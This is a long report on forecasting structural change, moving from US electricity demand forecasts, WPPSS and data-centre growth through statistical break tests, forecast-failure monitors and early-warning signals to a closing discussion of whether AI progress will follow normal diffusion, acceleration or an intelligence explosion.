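Two extra years of data make a weak test, and Chern and colleagues acknowledged that they had too little data for a stricter one. They forecast growth of 4.5 per cent a year from 1976 to 1990, or 4.1 per cent if prices were high. Actual growth was about 3 per cent. The forecast was much closer than the old trend, but even a model with the right relationships depends on forecasts of prices and incomes.

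### How the forecasts came down

The North American Electric Reliability Council (NERC), an industry body, has published utilities' combined forecasts since 1974. *The NERC Fan in Retrospect and Lessons for the Future* (Nelson, Peck and Uhler, 1989) noted that the projections had been too high and that the projected growth rate had fallen every year. Plotted on one chart, the successive forecasts spread out like a fan.

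The second column below gives the utilities' ten-year forecasts, taken from the National Renewable Energy Laboratory's summary *Analysis Examines Recent Projections of Electric Power Demand*. The third shows what a planner would have forecast by averaging growth over the previous ten years, assuming growth of 7 per cent a year until 1973 and 2.5 per cent afterwards. The last shows how far demand would have differed from the utilities' forecast after ten years if it had grown by 3 per cent a year, roughly the actual rate from 1975 to 1990.

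| Year of forecast | Utilities' forecast, per year | Average of previous ten years | Forecast error after ten years at 3% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 5.7% | 5.7% | 30% too high |
| 1979 | 4.7% | 4.8% | 18% too high |
| 1981 | 3.4% | 3.9% | 4% too high |
| 1983 | 2.8% | 3.0% | 2% too low |
| 1985 | 2.2% | 2.5% | 7% too low |
| 1989 | 1.9% | 2.5% | 10% too low |

The forecast first fell to 3 per cent in 1982, nine years after the break. Until then it declined about as fast as a ten-year average of growth rates would have. The utilities may not have calculated such an average, but they gave the old growth rate about as much weight as if they had.

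Utilities had some reason to be cautious, since nobody could know in 1975 whether a recession and an oil shock would have lasting effects. National Economic Research Associates' *NERC summary load forecasts*, a study of the forecasts from 1974 to 1983, attributes their excess to an unexpected economic slowdown. It adds that utilities either did not expect high prices to last or did not realise how strongly customers would respond to them.

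Planning methods changed slowly too. While planners at the oil company Shell were working with several scenarios, most utilities still published a single forecast. *Analysis of Electric Utility Load Forecasting* (1983), by Congress's audit office, the GAO, reported that many small utilities still relied on trend analysis and that most utilities left conservation out of their forecasts.

The utilities then overcorrected. Demand revived in the second half of 1983, but they cut their forecasts again. *Current utility long-term forecasts of electric demand*, an article on these cuts in the trade journal *Public Utilities Fortnightly*, notes that utilities blamed the surge on the weather and may have overlooked falling real prices. Hudson (1993), in *Analysis of Recent Projections of Electric Power Demand*, adds that many utilities by then had a reason to forecast low. A high forecast would have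 put pressure on them to commit to large new plants, which they now wanted to avoid.

Other forecasts, which the National Academies reviewed in the mid-1980s, ranged from a decline of 0.8 per cent a year to growth of 4.5 per cent.

### How lead times turned errors into losses

These mistakes were expensive because utilities had to commit to large plants about ten years ahead. A utility that planned for 7 per cent annual growth and got 2.6 per cent ended up with about 50 per cent more capacity than it needed, according to the lead-time formula. Demand growing at the new rate would take about 16 years to catch up with that capacity.

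Utilities avoided the worst of this by cancelling plants. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, they cancelled more than 100 nuclear units between 1972 and 1983, more than twice the number of coal units they cancelled. They had spent nearly $10 billion, in 1982 dollars, on 26 of the abandoned sites. Even so, the country's generating capacity grew by almost 50 per cent between 1973 and 1982. The reserve margin (spare capacity as a percentage of peak demand) rose from 21 per cent to a high of about 37 per cent, as utilities finished plants they had begun before they accepted that slower growth would last.

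Delaying a plant was expensive. In one of the Office's examples, a nuclear plant that takes 12 years to build instead of eight costs about 14 per cent more after inflation, mainly because the utility pays interest for longer. Nuclear lead times were also getting longer even when utilities did not choose to delay. They rose from about 60 to 80 months for plants that received construction permits between 1966 and 1971, and averaged 120 months for those with permits from 1971 to 1974. Coal plants still took about 60 months, so a utility that chose coal could wait for several more years of data before deciding to build.

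### The Washington Public Power Supply System

The Washington Public Power Supply System, an agency through which public utilities in Washington State built power plants together, set out to build five nuclear plants in the 1970s. It completed only one and defaulted on the debt for plants 4 and 5.

Financial History (2022), a magazine on the history of finance, traces the case for these two plants to a forecast by a trade group of the region's utilities. The group did no economic modelling of its own. It collected the separate forecasts of more than 115 customers of the Bonneville Power Administration, the federal agency that sells power in the region, and reported the total:

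| Year of forecast | Forecast for 1981–82, average megawatts | Excess over actual use |
|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 19,199 | 27% |
| 1977 | 17,789 | 18% |
| 1981 | 16,105 | 7% |
| Actual use | 15,105 | – |

The 1974 forecast was off by about 4,100 megawatts, the full output of nearly four plants the size of the supply system's Hanford Number Two.

Members of the public questioned the need for the two plants and their cost. Many utilities hesitated to sign because they would have to pay their share even if the plants never produced electricity. But in June 1976 Donald Hodel, the head of Bonneville, warned that by mid-1983 Bonneville might be unable to supply utilities that stayed out. Within a month, 88 utilities and cooperatives had joined. The supply system sold $150 million of bonds for the plants in February 1977. That year the trade group cut its forecast by 1,400 megawatts, but the supply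 system held 14 more bond sales over four years, bringing the total to $2.25 billion.

In January 1982 the supply system cancelled both plants. The next year Washington's supreme court ruled that the state's public utilities had lacked the authority to sign the payment contracts. The supply system then defaulted on $2.25 billion of bonds, the largest municipal default in US history at the time.

A competing explanation is that cost overruns and poor management did more harm than the forecast. In 1975 the supply system expected the two plants to cost $2.25 billion. It raised the estimate to $3.56 billion before it sold the first bonds, so the bonds covered less than two-thirds of what it then expected to need. *Financial History* blames much of the overrun on managers who had little experience of large, complex projects.

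National figures support this explanation. Utilities across the country had overestimated demand, so that error cannot explain why only some finished their plants at a reasonable cost. Among plants of the same generation, Duke Power's McGuire station cost about $840 per kilowatt, while Long Island Lighting expected its Shoreham plant to cost $3,500 per kilowatt. The Office of Technology Assessment reported that costs were 8 to 10 per cent lower for each site where the same utility had already built a nuclear plant.

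But better management would only have given the Northwest two cheaper plants it did not yet need. An accurate forecast would probably have stopped the utilities from starting them. The two explanations also overlap, because overruns raise electricity prices and higher prices reduce demand. The forecast best explains why the utilities committed to the plants, and the overruns help explain why the supply system could not finish them.

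### Ranges and options in the Northwest

In 1980 Congress passed the Northwest Power Act, which set up a regional planning council and required it to forecast demand at least 20 years ahead. The council chose to publish a range of forecasts. The Northwest Power and Conservation Council's *Draft Fourth Northwest Conservation and Electric Power Plan* describes five, from low to high, each with its own assumptions about what drives demand. The two extremes are plausible but unlikely, and most of the planning concerns the range between medium-low and medium-high. The council also calculates demand and prices together, so if a plan requires expensive new plants, the higher prices reduce the demand forecast.

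The council's plans also separated preparing to build a plant from building it. A utility could choose a site, design the plant and obtain the licences, then put the project aside until demand required it, in effect buying an option to build.

Suppose a plant takes ten years and costs $2 billion, of which preparation takes four years and costs $100 million. A utility that prepares the plant and then drops it loses $100 million. If demand does grow, the utility can have the plant in six years instead of ten. It can also decide whether to build with less uncertainty, because it has to forecast demand only six years ahead. If growth could be anywhere between 0.5 and 3 per cent a year, the high forecast is 28 per cent above the low one after ten years, but only 16 per cent after six.

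The ranges worked fairly well at first. Actual demand in 1994 was between the medium-low and medium-high forecasts of every earlier plan except the 1986 plan. The council had lowered the 1986 forecasts after the timber industry declined and aluminium smelters ran into trouble, and it had not foreseen how much high-technology industry would grow.

Later forecast ranges were less accurate. Winkel (2014) reported in *Low Load Growth, and What It Means for Utilities* that the region's demand had grown by only 0.4 per cent a year since 1995 and that its winter peak had not grown at all. The Northwest Power and Conservation Council's *Seventh Power Plan Regional Load Forecast to Be Lower* (2015) put the new high forecast for 2030 at about the level of the previous plan's low one. A planner who had treated the earlier range as the limits of what could happen would have prepared almost entirely for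 demand above the new range.

Utilities elsewhere in the West had similar trouble. Carvallo, Larsen and colleagues (2016), in *Load Forecasting in Electric Utility Integrated Resource Planning*, compared the plans of 12 Western utilities with what happened up to 2014. All but one had overestimated growth in energy use, and later plans repeated the mistake even after years of slow growth. The utilities tested higher and lower forecasts. This helps only if it changes what a utility does, and their plans generally did not specify what they would do if one of these forecasts came true. What they built also bore little relation to actual changes in demand.

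### Data centres and the end of flat demand

By the 2010s, slow growth was the normal expectation nationwide. *Demand Growth and the New Normal* (Faruqui and Shultz, 2012) noted that NERC's forecast of annual growth in summer peak demand had fallen from 1.79 per cent in 2002 to 1.23 per cent in 2011. The forecast later dropped below 1 per cent, the lowest on record according to the trade publication Utility Dive, and NERC expected the decline to continue.

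Data centres have since led many utilities to forecast much faster growth. In September 2025 the consultancy E3 published a study for utilities in the greater Northwest. It assumed that demand would grow by about 2.5 per cent a year until 2030, whereas ten years earlier the regional council had expected 0.5 to 1 per cent a year for a somewhat smaller area. E3 projected a shortfall of 8.7 gigawatts by 2030, about as much power as Oregon uses.

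In *The Northwest Hasn't Learned the Lessons of WPPSS ("Whoops")*, Feinstein (2026) objects that utilities are again using one uncertain forecast to justify expensive plants, this time gas-fired ones. The shortfall in E3's study shrinks to about 5.6 gigawatts once E3 counts plants already planned. Other regional studies include scenarios for winter demand ranging from a decline of 0.5 per cent a year to growth of 3.2 per cent. After five years, demand in the highest scenario is about 20 per cent above demand in the lowest. Feinstein works for Sightline, a think tank that favours clean energy, and the region's utilities paid for E3's study, so both sides have an interest in the answer.

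Past demand does not settle the question. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Electricity Demand Growth and Data Centers* (2025) found no evidence of explosive growth in recent national figures, though demand had grown in some states. Total and commercial electricity use in the US were both lower in 2023 than in 2022. In Washington State, demand fell by 2 per cent between 2014 and 2024.

However, a fast-growing sector can have little effect on national totals for years. If data centres use 4 per cent of a country's electricity and grow by 20 per cent a year, while all other use stays flat, total demand at first grows by only 0.8 per cent a year. After ten years, data centres use about a fifth of the total, and total demand grows by about 4 per cent a year. Flat demand up to 2023 is therefore compatible with a new regime, if the sector keeps growing at that pace.

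Utilities cannot forecast demand by simply adding up developers' requests either, because a developer can ask several utilities for a connection but build at only one site. If every developer applied in three places, the region's total would be three times the real demand, and a utility that saw only its own requests would not notice. The forecast behind plants 4 and 5 also came from adding up separate utilities' figures. Oregon's 2025 data-centre law may discourage speculative requests, because it requires utilities to charge large users for the power and grid upgrades they need. These charges also protect other customers if the forecast is wrong.

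A utility can also reduce what it has to build by asking data centres to use less power when supplies are tight. Texas requires new large users to be able to cut back, and Portland General Electric offers faster connections to data centres that agree to do so. In a study by Sylvan Energy Analytics, such cutbacks eliminated the Northwest's shortfall in two of five scenarios for 2030 and kept it below 1.2 gigawatts in two others. With E3's growth forecast, the shortfall was still 3.1 gigawatts.

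The case for growth in Northwest electricity demand is stronger than the recent record suggests. Forecasters there broadly agree that demand will rise but disagree about how much. Utilities have little time to find out, because gas turbine suppliers have orders backed up to 2030, when a shortfall is projected. Puget Sound Energy, Washington's largest utility, has already contracted for six turbines.

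## How to tell which kind of change is under way

US electricity demand stopped growing in 1974, but utilities' ten-year forecasts of demand growth did not fall to 3 per cent a year until 1982. Better methods could have shortened that delay. Statisticians can test a past record for breaks or monitor whether a model's forecast errors have grown. Ecologists and climate scientists look for slower recovery from disturbances before a tipping point. A planner can also directly check the assumptions behind a plan.

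### Break tests on the past record

A break test compares how well a model fits a past record with one set of parameters and with two, one before some date and one after. The economist Gregory Chow published the standard version for a known date in 1960. Suppose demand grew by these percentages over 20 years, and a new law took effect after year 12:

- Years 1 to 12: 7, 9, 5, 8, 6, 7, 9, 5, 8, 6, 7, 7
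- Years 13 to 20: 6, 7, 3, 8, 4, 6, 6, 4

Average growth was 7 per cent before the law and 5.5 per cent after it. Let S be the sum of squared deviations from the overall average of 6.4, which is 50.8. Let S₀ and S₁ be the same sums for the two periods, each measured from its own average. Both are 20. The test statistic is

F = (S − S₀ − S₁) / ((S₀ + S₁)/(T − 2)) = 10.8 / (40/18) = 4.9

where T is the number of years and 2 is the number of averages. If growth had not changed, F would exceed 4.4 only 5 per cent of the time, so the planner can conclude that it did change.

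This holds only if the planner picked the date without looking at the figures. Even then, as Boldea and Hall (2025), in *Testing for multiple change-points in macroeconometrics*, warn, a significant result may reflect a change at some other date. It has therefore become common to treat the date as unknown. The sup-F test calculates F for every eligible date and uses the largest value:

| Last year before the supposed break | F |
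|---|---|
| 5 | 0.9 |
| 7 | 3.6 |
| 10 | 3.0 |
| 12 | 4.9 |
| 14 | 6.2 |
| 16 | 4.3 |

The largest F value is 6.2, and it occurs two years after the true break. It is also below the 5 per cent threshold for a search like this, which is about 8.6 in large samples because the largest of many F values is often high by chance. A planner who had an outside reason to suspect year 12 would therefore find a break in these figures, but one who had to search for the date would not. If growth had fallen by three points instead of one and a half, F at year 12 would have been 19.4, and the search would also have found the break.

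### Several breaks

Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron extended the method to several breaks in 1998. Boldea and Hall describe the usual steps:

1. Test for no breaks against at least one. If the test does not reject "no breaks", treat the model as stable.
2. If it does, put a break at the date that gives the best fit, and search each of the two resulting segments for another.
3. Continue until a search finds no further break or the count reaches a maximum, usually five.

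Each extra test increases the chance of finding a break that is not there. Boldea and Hall suggest a Bonferroni correction, which divides the acceptable error rate among the tests. With up to five tests and an overall limit of 5 per cent, each test is allowed an error rate of 1 per cent. In the example above, this raises the threshold from about 8.6 to about 12.3, which also makes real breaks harder to find.

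Casini and Perron (2018) note in *Structural Breaks in Time Series* that a procedure that looks for breaks one at a time can stop too early. Suppose growth is 7 per cent for eight years, 4 per cent for four, and then 7 per cent for another eight. Wherever a planner splits this record in two, average growth in the two parts differs by at most one percentage point, although growth fell by three. The search for a first break may therefore find nothing, and the procedure ends there. Casini and Perron recommend starting instead with a double-maximum test, which compares "no breaks" with every number of breaks up to a set maximum.

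The standard thresholds also assume constant volatility, which most economic series lack. Output and inflation, for example, became steadier after 1984 and probably more volatile again after 2008. Boldea and Hall recommend calculating the threshold from the data with a bootstrap. The analyst fits the model without a break, multiplies each year's error by a random number (plus or minus one, for instance), and adds the results to the fitted values to create an artificial record without a break. Repeating this several hundred times and calculating F each time shows how large F gets by chance in data with the same uneven volatility.

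Even when a break is clear, its date may be uncertain. Casini and Perron report that the usual confidence intervals fail to include the true date too often when the break is small. The most accurate alternative can give an interval as long as the entire record.

### Why recent breaks are hard to see

Analysts usually do not search for breaks in the first and last 15 per cent of the record, because a test needs enough observations on both sides of a break. The search therefore excludes the end of the record, which planners care about most.

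Suppose growth in the example had stayed at about 7 per cent until year 18 and then fallen by three percentage points, with the same yearly ups and downs. The search covers only breaks after years 3 to 17, and the largest F among those dates is 5.4, well below the threshold. The true break date, which is outside that range, would give an F of 10.4. Analysts using this kind of search on annual growth figures from 1947 could not have tested 1973 as a break date until they had the figures for 1978.

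Excluding less of the record at each end lets a test look for more recent breaks, but it also raises the rate of false alarms. Van Norden (2010), in *Current Trends in the Analysis of Canadian Productivity Growth*, simulated 10,000 monthly records without a break, each about 54 years long. A test meant to give false alarms in 5 per cent of records gave them in 5.9 per cent when it excluded 15 per cent of the record at each end, and in 8.6 per cent when it excluded 5 per cent. Using a shorter record doesn't help, because the test's accuracy depends on how many observations follow the break. In ten-year records, even a test that excluded 20 per cent at each end gave false alarms about 9 per cent of the time.

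US productivity in the 1990s shows how long it can take to recognise a structural change. Economists now generally date its acceleration to the middle of the decade. But as late as 1998, ordinary tests still indicated that the rise was cyclical, and forecasters' estimates of long-run growth changed little until 1999, then jumped in 2000. Hansen (2001), in *The New Econometrics of Structural Change*, applied these newer tests to productivity in durable-goods manufacturing. According to van Norden, Hansen found a break in the mid-1990s using data up to 2001. Hansen excluded only 5 per cent of the data at each end, but the result remained significant at the 1 per cent level after van Norden corrected for this.

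A different test, which Donald Andrews published in 2003, works near the end of the record. It measures whether the latest errors are unusually large compared with errors over the whole record. van Norden applied it to Canadian productivity and simulated how soon it would detect a lasting rise in trend growth from 1.4 per cent a year:

| New trend growth | Time until detection is about as likely as not |
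|---|---|
| 2.1% | about 5 years |
| 2.8% | about 6 quarters |
| 4.2% | less than a year |

These times assume that the analyst tests the right date and that nobody revises the data afterwards, but neither assumption held in practice. Van Norden repeated the test on every quarterly edition of the Canadian figures from 1990 to 2009. Strong evidence of a break in early 1999 disappeared when statisticians revised the GDP figures in May 2002. More often, revisions produced evidence of a break years after the event. Most of the apparent breaks were in data from recessions, when a temporary fall is easy to mistake for a lasting one.

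Models that estimate the probability of being in a given regime can be just as unstable. James Kahn and Robert Rich built one for US productivity. In September 2006, it put the probability that the economy had been in the low-growth state early that year at well under 10 per cent. By December 2008, its estimate for the same period had risen to well over 95 per cent, and fifteen months later it was below 60 per cent.

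### When acceleration looks like a break

A break test can also mistake acceleration for a change of structure. In the hyperbolic example from the start of this report, the growth rate doubled every time the quantity doubled, although the law stayed the same. A test for constant average growth would find a break in that series because its model allows only one growth rate. A test of whether the law's parameters, g and φ, stayed constant would find no break.

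Permanent shocks can also look like a series of breaks over a short period. In the cost model that Farmer and Lafond used, every shock shifts all later values, so costs wander. Boldea and Hall note that analysts make the opposite mistake too, taking a broken trend for a wandering one.

The planner should therefore test the parameters that the plan holds fixed. If the plan assumes 7 per cent growth, the planner should test whether average growth has changed. If it assumes that growth rises with size, the planner should test whether the strength of that relationship has changed, because the plan already assumes that growth will go up.

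### Forecast failure

A planner who already uses a model can check its errors instead of its parameters. Raffaella Giacomini and Barbara Rossi defined a forecast breakdown as a model performing worse on new data than on the data used to fit it. *Testing for a Forecast Accuracy Breakdown under Long Memory* (Kreye and Sibbertsen, 2024) explains that Giacomini and Rossi's test compares average squared errors before and after a date chosen in advance. The test misses many breakdowns if that date is wrong.

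Perron and Yohei Yamamoto removed the need to choose a date. Their test fits the model to an early part of the record, forecasts the rest, and looks for a jump in the average size of the forecast errors. It repeats this with different cut-offs between fitting and forecasting and uses the strongest result.

The model used to detect a break has to stay as it was first fitted. In the 20-year example, a planner who forecasts 7 per cent every year has an average squared error of 1.7 in the first 12 years and 4.75 in the last eight. If the planner instead forecasts the average of the previous four years, the error rises only from 2.2 to 3.6. Updating improves the forecasts after the break but makes the break harder to detect. Lucas noticed the same problem in the 1970s, when economists regularly re-estimated their equations. A planner can use an updated model for decisions and keep the original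 as a control.

A forecast can break down without the model being wrong. If demand becomes more volatile around the same average, squared errors rise even though the old forecast is still the best available. Kreye and Sibbertsen adapted the test to series in which the effects of shocks fade very slowly, because such series can produce false breaks. They found a breakdown in forecasts of European electricity prices after the energy crisis that began in 2021, but mixed results for the United States. The planner still has to find out whether the average, the volatility or both have changed.

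How much errors grow also depends on the forecasting method. In Sprangers, Challu and colleagues (2026), in *SynForecast*, the authors generated artificial monthly series of 144 observations, then made copies that were identical until a sudden shift in level. The shift was three times the series' typical standard deviation. They forecast the last 18 months of both versions with three methods, using five sets of 300 series. One method repeats the same month of the previous year. Another fits an exponential-smoothing model to the whole history, and the third is a neural network that uses only the latest 18 months. The table converts their results into percentage increases in forecast error:

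| Position of the break | Repeat last year | Exponential smoothing | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72 months before the forecast | 0% | 9% | 1% |
| 18 months before | 0% | 10% | 47% |
| 6 months before | 113% | 19% | 195% |
| 1 month before | 160% | 179% | 266% |
| 6 months into the forecast period | 113% | 159% | 186% |

None of the methods forecast accurately when the break came one month before the forecast. Six months after a break, the smoothing model had mostly adjusted, while the other two had errors more than twice as large as normal. The 47 per cent figure for the neural network is very uncertain. The experiment covers only one kind of break, and the authors work for the company that makes the software used to generate the data.

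An error spike that soon fades is poor evidence that the old structure has returned. The shift in these series was permanent, but errors fell back to near normal once each method had enough data from the new level.

### Quick detection and false alarms

A running monitor checks each new observation as it arrives. One of the simplest is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM. To watch for growth that falls short of a forecast, the planner calculates

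Cₜ = max(0, Cₜ₋₁ + zₜ − 0.5)

Here z is the latest shortfall, divided by the standard deviation of past errors. Small errors leave C near zero, but repeated shortfalls accumulate. The planner raises an alarm when C exceeds a threshold h. For monthly data with independent errors, the average results are as follows:

| Threshold h | Time between false alarms | Delay for a shift of one standard deviation | Delay for half a standard deviation |
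|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 years | 6 months | 17 months |
| 4 | 28 years | 8 months | 27 months |
| 5 | 78 years | 10 months | 38 months |

Raising h from 3 to 5 makes false alarms about eight times rarer. It delays detection of a large shift by only four months, but delays detection of a small one by 21 months. False alarms also become more frequent as the number of series grows. A planner who watches 20 independent series with h at 4 can expect a false alarm about every 17 months. False alarms are even more frequent if good and bad months come in runs, as good and bad years did in Farmer and Lafond's cost data.

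Economists also use CUSUM tests on complete past records. Casini and Perron advise against relying on tests that do not model the break explicitly, because these can become less likely to find a break as it gets larger. If an analyst estimates normal variation from the whole record, a large break inflates the estimate, which makes the break harder to detect. A monitor that takes its standard deviation from a period before the break avoids this problem.

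In the US electricity case, a monitor would have raised an alarm almost at once. If the usual forecast error was about one percentage point, the shortfall of about seven points in 1974 would have pushed C to about 6.5, above every threshold in the table. But a deep recession and a one-off oil shock would have set off the same alarm. Utilities could see that demand had fallen short, but they did not know whether the change would last, and no monitor could have shown that in 1974.

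How long a planner can wait for more data depends on the lead time of the decision. A two-year delay in detecting a change matters little to someone who can change course in six months. But a utility that has to commit to a plant ten years ahead would make two more years of commitments based on the old forecast.

### Early-warning signals

Tests of past errors can detect a change only after it has happened. Before some tipping points, however, a system recovers more slowly from small disturbances, and ordinary data can show this. Each reading resembles the previous one more closely, so autocorrelation (the correlation between successive readings) rises. New disturbances also add to earlier ones that haven't yet faded, so variance rises.

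For small random disturbances, the tipping equation from the section on how a structure changes gives these values, with one reading per unit of time:

| Outside condition r | Autocorrelation | Variance, compared with r = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.14 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 0.27 | 1.5 |
| 0.3 | 0.42 | 2.3 |
| 0.35 | 0.59 | 3.8 |
| 0.38 | 0.83 | 11 |
| 0.384 | 0.92 | 25 |

The system tips when r passes 0.385. Most of the rise in variance comes very late, and early changes in autocorrelation are hard to measure. With 50 readings, an estimate of autocorrelation is typically off by about 0.13, so a planner could not reliably distinguish 0.27 from 0.42. A planner who waits for a clear signal may therefore have little time to act.

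In *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts*, Stephen Carpenter and colleagues (2011) tested whether warning signals appear before a regime shift in a whole lake. Over three years they gradually added predatory fish to destabilise the lake's food web, and they monitored a neighbouring lake for comparison. Warning signals appeared in the altered lake more than a year before the transition was complete. The comparison lake makes this much stronger evidence than a record of a single collapse, but the experiment altered only one lake, and the researchers knew in advance what kind of change to expect.

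Most evidence for slowing as a warning sign comes from past collapses. In *Slowing down as an early warning signal for abrupt climate change*, Vasilis Dakos and colleagues (2008) found slowing before all eight of the ancient abrupt climate shifts they examined. Carl Boettiger and Alan Hastings (2012) objected to this way of choosing cases in *Early warning signals and the prosecutor's fallacy*. They simulated systems that were not approaching any threshold and selected the ones that had made a transition by chance. In the selected systems, common warning statistics gave false positives unusually often. A system that happens to drift a long way in one direction will show high autocorrelation and variance just before it crosses over, even though its recovery has not weakened.

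The fallacy in the title of Boettiger and Hastings's paper is to confuse how often a signal precedes a collapse with how often a collapse follows the signal. Suppose 5 per cent of lakes are about to tip, and the signal appears in 80 per cent of those and 20 per cent of the others. In a study of collapsed lakes, the signal would have an 80 per cent success rate. But only 17 per cent of all lakes with the signal would be about to tip (0.04 divided by 0.23). Boettiger and Hastings noted that replicated experiments avoid this bias. Historical studies need to include systems that did not collapse.

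### Dating a collapse of the Atlantic circulation

The Atlantic meridional overturning circulation carries warm surface water north and returns cold water at depth. Peter and Susanne Ditlevsen (2023), in *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation*, used early-warning statistics to estimate when the circulation might collapse. Direct measurements go back only to 2004, so they used sea surface temperatures in the northern Atlantic since 1870 as a stand-in for its strength. They assumed that the circulation was approaching a fold, the threshold in the tipping equation, and extrapolated to an estimated collapse around the middle of this century, with a 95 per cent range of 2025 to 2095.

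Maya Ben-Yami and colleagues (2024) replied in *Uncertainties too large to predict tipping times of major Earth system components from historical data*. They pointed to uncertainty from the assumed mechanism, indirect measurements and gaps in old temperature records. When they took these into account, the estimated date ranged from 2050 to 8065.

A simplified calculation shows why the dates spread so widely. Suppose a system's recovery rate was 1 a century ago, conditions have worsened steadily since, and the recovery rate has to fall to zero before the system tips. Near a fold, the square of the recovery rate falls in a straight line. For some other thresholds, the rate itself does:

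| Recovery rate now | Years left if it is a fold | Years left if the rate falls in a straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 96 | 233 |
| 0.8 | 178 | 400 |
| 0.9 | 426 | 900 |

An error of 0.1 in today's recovery rate, or assuming the wrong kind of threshold, can more than double the estimated time left. Ben-Yami and colleagues have the better case on the date, but their result still allows for a collapse of the circulation this century. A planner can treat slower recovery as a reason to keep a larger safety margin without relying on a forecast of the year of collapse.

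Several kinds of regime change can occur without early-warning signals such as slowing recovery. A large shock can tip a system whose recovery has not slowed. When conditions change too fast, a system may tip before the signal has time to build up. There is no prior loss of stability when a court judgment breaks up a company, as happened to the Bell system, when a fast-growing sector overtakes the rest of an economy, or when a new method becomes cheaper than the old one. In Hansen and Prescott's model, wages follow their usual pattern until the first factory opens. The absence of early-warning signals is therefore weak evidence that a structure is safe.

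### Checks on the structure itself

A planner can look for these quieter changes by checking the assumptions one at a time:

| Check | Answer that suggests acceleration | Answer that suggests regime change |
|---|---|---|
| Is the old constraint still binding? | Relaxing it adds about as much output as before | Relaxing it adds much less, and something else now limits growth |
| Has output begun to feed back into its own inputs? | Growth depends on size as strongly as before | An input that used to grow independently now grows with output, or an old link has disappeared |
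| Is a fast sector's share rising? | Its output grows quickly, but its share of spending is flat or falling | Its share of spending rises and noticeably changes total growth |
| Do the key ratios still hold? | Both quantities grow faster and the ratio stays in its usual range | The ratio keeps moving out of its range in one direction |

The most direct measure of a constraint is how much an extra unit of the scarce resource adds to output. By this measure, land in England had lost nearly half its importance by 1860, according to Bouscasse and colleagues' preferred estimate. Where nobody can estimate this, prices may help. If a resource limits growth, buyers should bid up its price as the economy expands. The value of US farmland instead fell steeply relative to GDP. A low price can also mean that the resource has become more plentiful, so the planner has to check quantities as well.

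To check for feedback, the planner can compare growth at different sizes. In the growth law X′ = gX^φ,

φ = 1 + ln(later growth rate / earlier growth rate) / ln(later size / earlier size)

If the growth rate rises from 5 to 10 per cent while the quantity doubles, φ is 2. If it then rises to 20 per cent with the next doubling, φ is still 2 and the same law is producing the acceleration. If it instead stays at 10 per cent during that doubling, φ has dropped to 1. The growth rate has not fallen, but the feedback that had been raising it has stopped. For world population, φ fell further, from about 2 to about 0, as the growth rate halved after 1968 while the population roughly doubled.

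The estimate needs several doublings to be reliable, because one good or bad decade can change it a lot. It also does not show which input has started to respond. To find that out, the planner has to examine the inputs themselves, for example by checking whether research spending now rises when sales do.

Planners can estimate when a fast sector will start to matter to total growth. In the earlier two-sector example with perfect substitutes, total growth was 3 + 37s per cent, where s is the fast sector's share. If a planner's forecasts of total growth are usually off by about one point, the sector matters once its share reaches 2.7 per cent. It reaches that share a little over three years after it was at 1 per cent, and almost 12 years before it makes up half the economy. A planner who waits for a break in the total loses most of that time to prepare. But many young sectors stop growing long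 before they reach half the economy, so crossing 2.7 per cent is a reason to model the sector separately, not to assume it will take over.

Ratios are useful because ordinary acceleration often doesn't change them. If electricity use and national output both grow twice as fast, the amount of electricity per extra dollar of output stays the same. In the United States that amount held steady for decades, then roughly halved after the mid-1970s. Intel's assumption that a processor took three years to reach the cheapest computers was also a kind of ratio between the speed of technical progress and the speed at which prices fell.

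Two unrelated series can appear connected because both are growing. Casini and Perron warn that some break tests reject stability even without a break if the two series never had a lasting relationship. A planner should therefore rely on a ratio only if there is a reason for it to hold, such as a machine's fuel use or a legal requirement.

The checks can reveal a regime change before it appears in the statistics. In the electricity case, the key assumption that each new plant would lower the average cost of power began to fail around 1970, three or four years before demand departed from its trend. Utilities already had the cost figures. The increase could have been temporary, so they would next have needed to ask why costs were rising. Part of the cause was stricter safety and environmental rules, which utilities had little reason to expect governments to withdraw.

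## The dispute over artificial intelligence

Electricity planners can look back at the 1970s and see when growth slowed, but nobody can yet do this for artificial intelligence (AI). Informed people looking at much the same figures disagree about whether AI is spreading like earlier technologies, speeding up within the existing structure, or about to start a new regime.

### Three positions

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, hold the first view, which they set out in an April 2025 essay, "AI as Normal Technology." They compare AI to electricity and expect it to have profound effects, but at the pace of earlier general-purpose technologies. They argue that AI does good or harm when people deploy it, and that many slow steps separate a new capability from its effects.

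In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides on the essay, Narayanan divides these steps into four stages. Developers first create a capability, such as a language model, and then build a product on it, such as a code editor. Early users try the product, for example to make simple apps. Finally, people and organisations adapt how they work, which may require new laws or collective decisions. A better model does little to speed up this last stage. Air traffic control, for instance, still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the drawbacks of not modernising it are obvious.

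A second possibility is that each generation of AI models helps somewhat in developing the next, but the pace of progress still depends mainly on developers adding chips, staff and money. Progress can then be fast, and even accelerate, without becoming self-sustaining. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, models this case among others. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, tentatively conclude that it describes the present, though they think the feedback is getting stronger.

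The third position is that a new regime will begin once AI can do the research that improves it. The mathematician I. J. Good introduced this idea in 1965 as an "intelligence explosion", a name Yudkowsky later used for one of his three schools. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025), a report from the research organisation Forethought, distinguishes three feedback loops. AI could write better AI software, design better chips, or (with robots) build more chips.

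| Loop | Work that AI takes over | Main delay | Chance that progress keeps accelerating | Possible gain before physical limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Research at AI developers | Months, to train a new model | about 50% | 10¹²-fold |
| Chip technology | Research at chip companies | Many months, to produce enough new chips | about 65% | 10⁶-fold |
| Chip production | Building and running chip factories | Years, to build new factories | about 80% | 10⁵-fold |

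Davidson and colleagues put the chance at about 90 per cent if all three loops operate together. They call their estimates very rough, and they assume that AI has already automated the work completely and that regulation or conflict does not interfere.

A loop keeps accelerating if doubling its inputs more than doubles its output, which is equivalent to an exponent φ above 1 in the growth equation. For software, Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate that each doubling of research input yields 1.2 doublings of output, or 2.3 times as much. But the estimate ranges from 0.4 to 3.6 doublings, or from 1.3 to 12 times the output, so the loop could either fade or keep accelerating.

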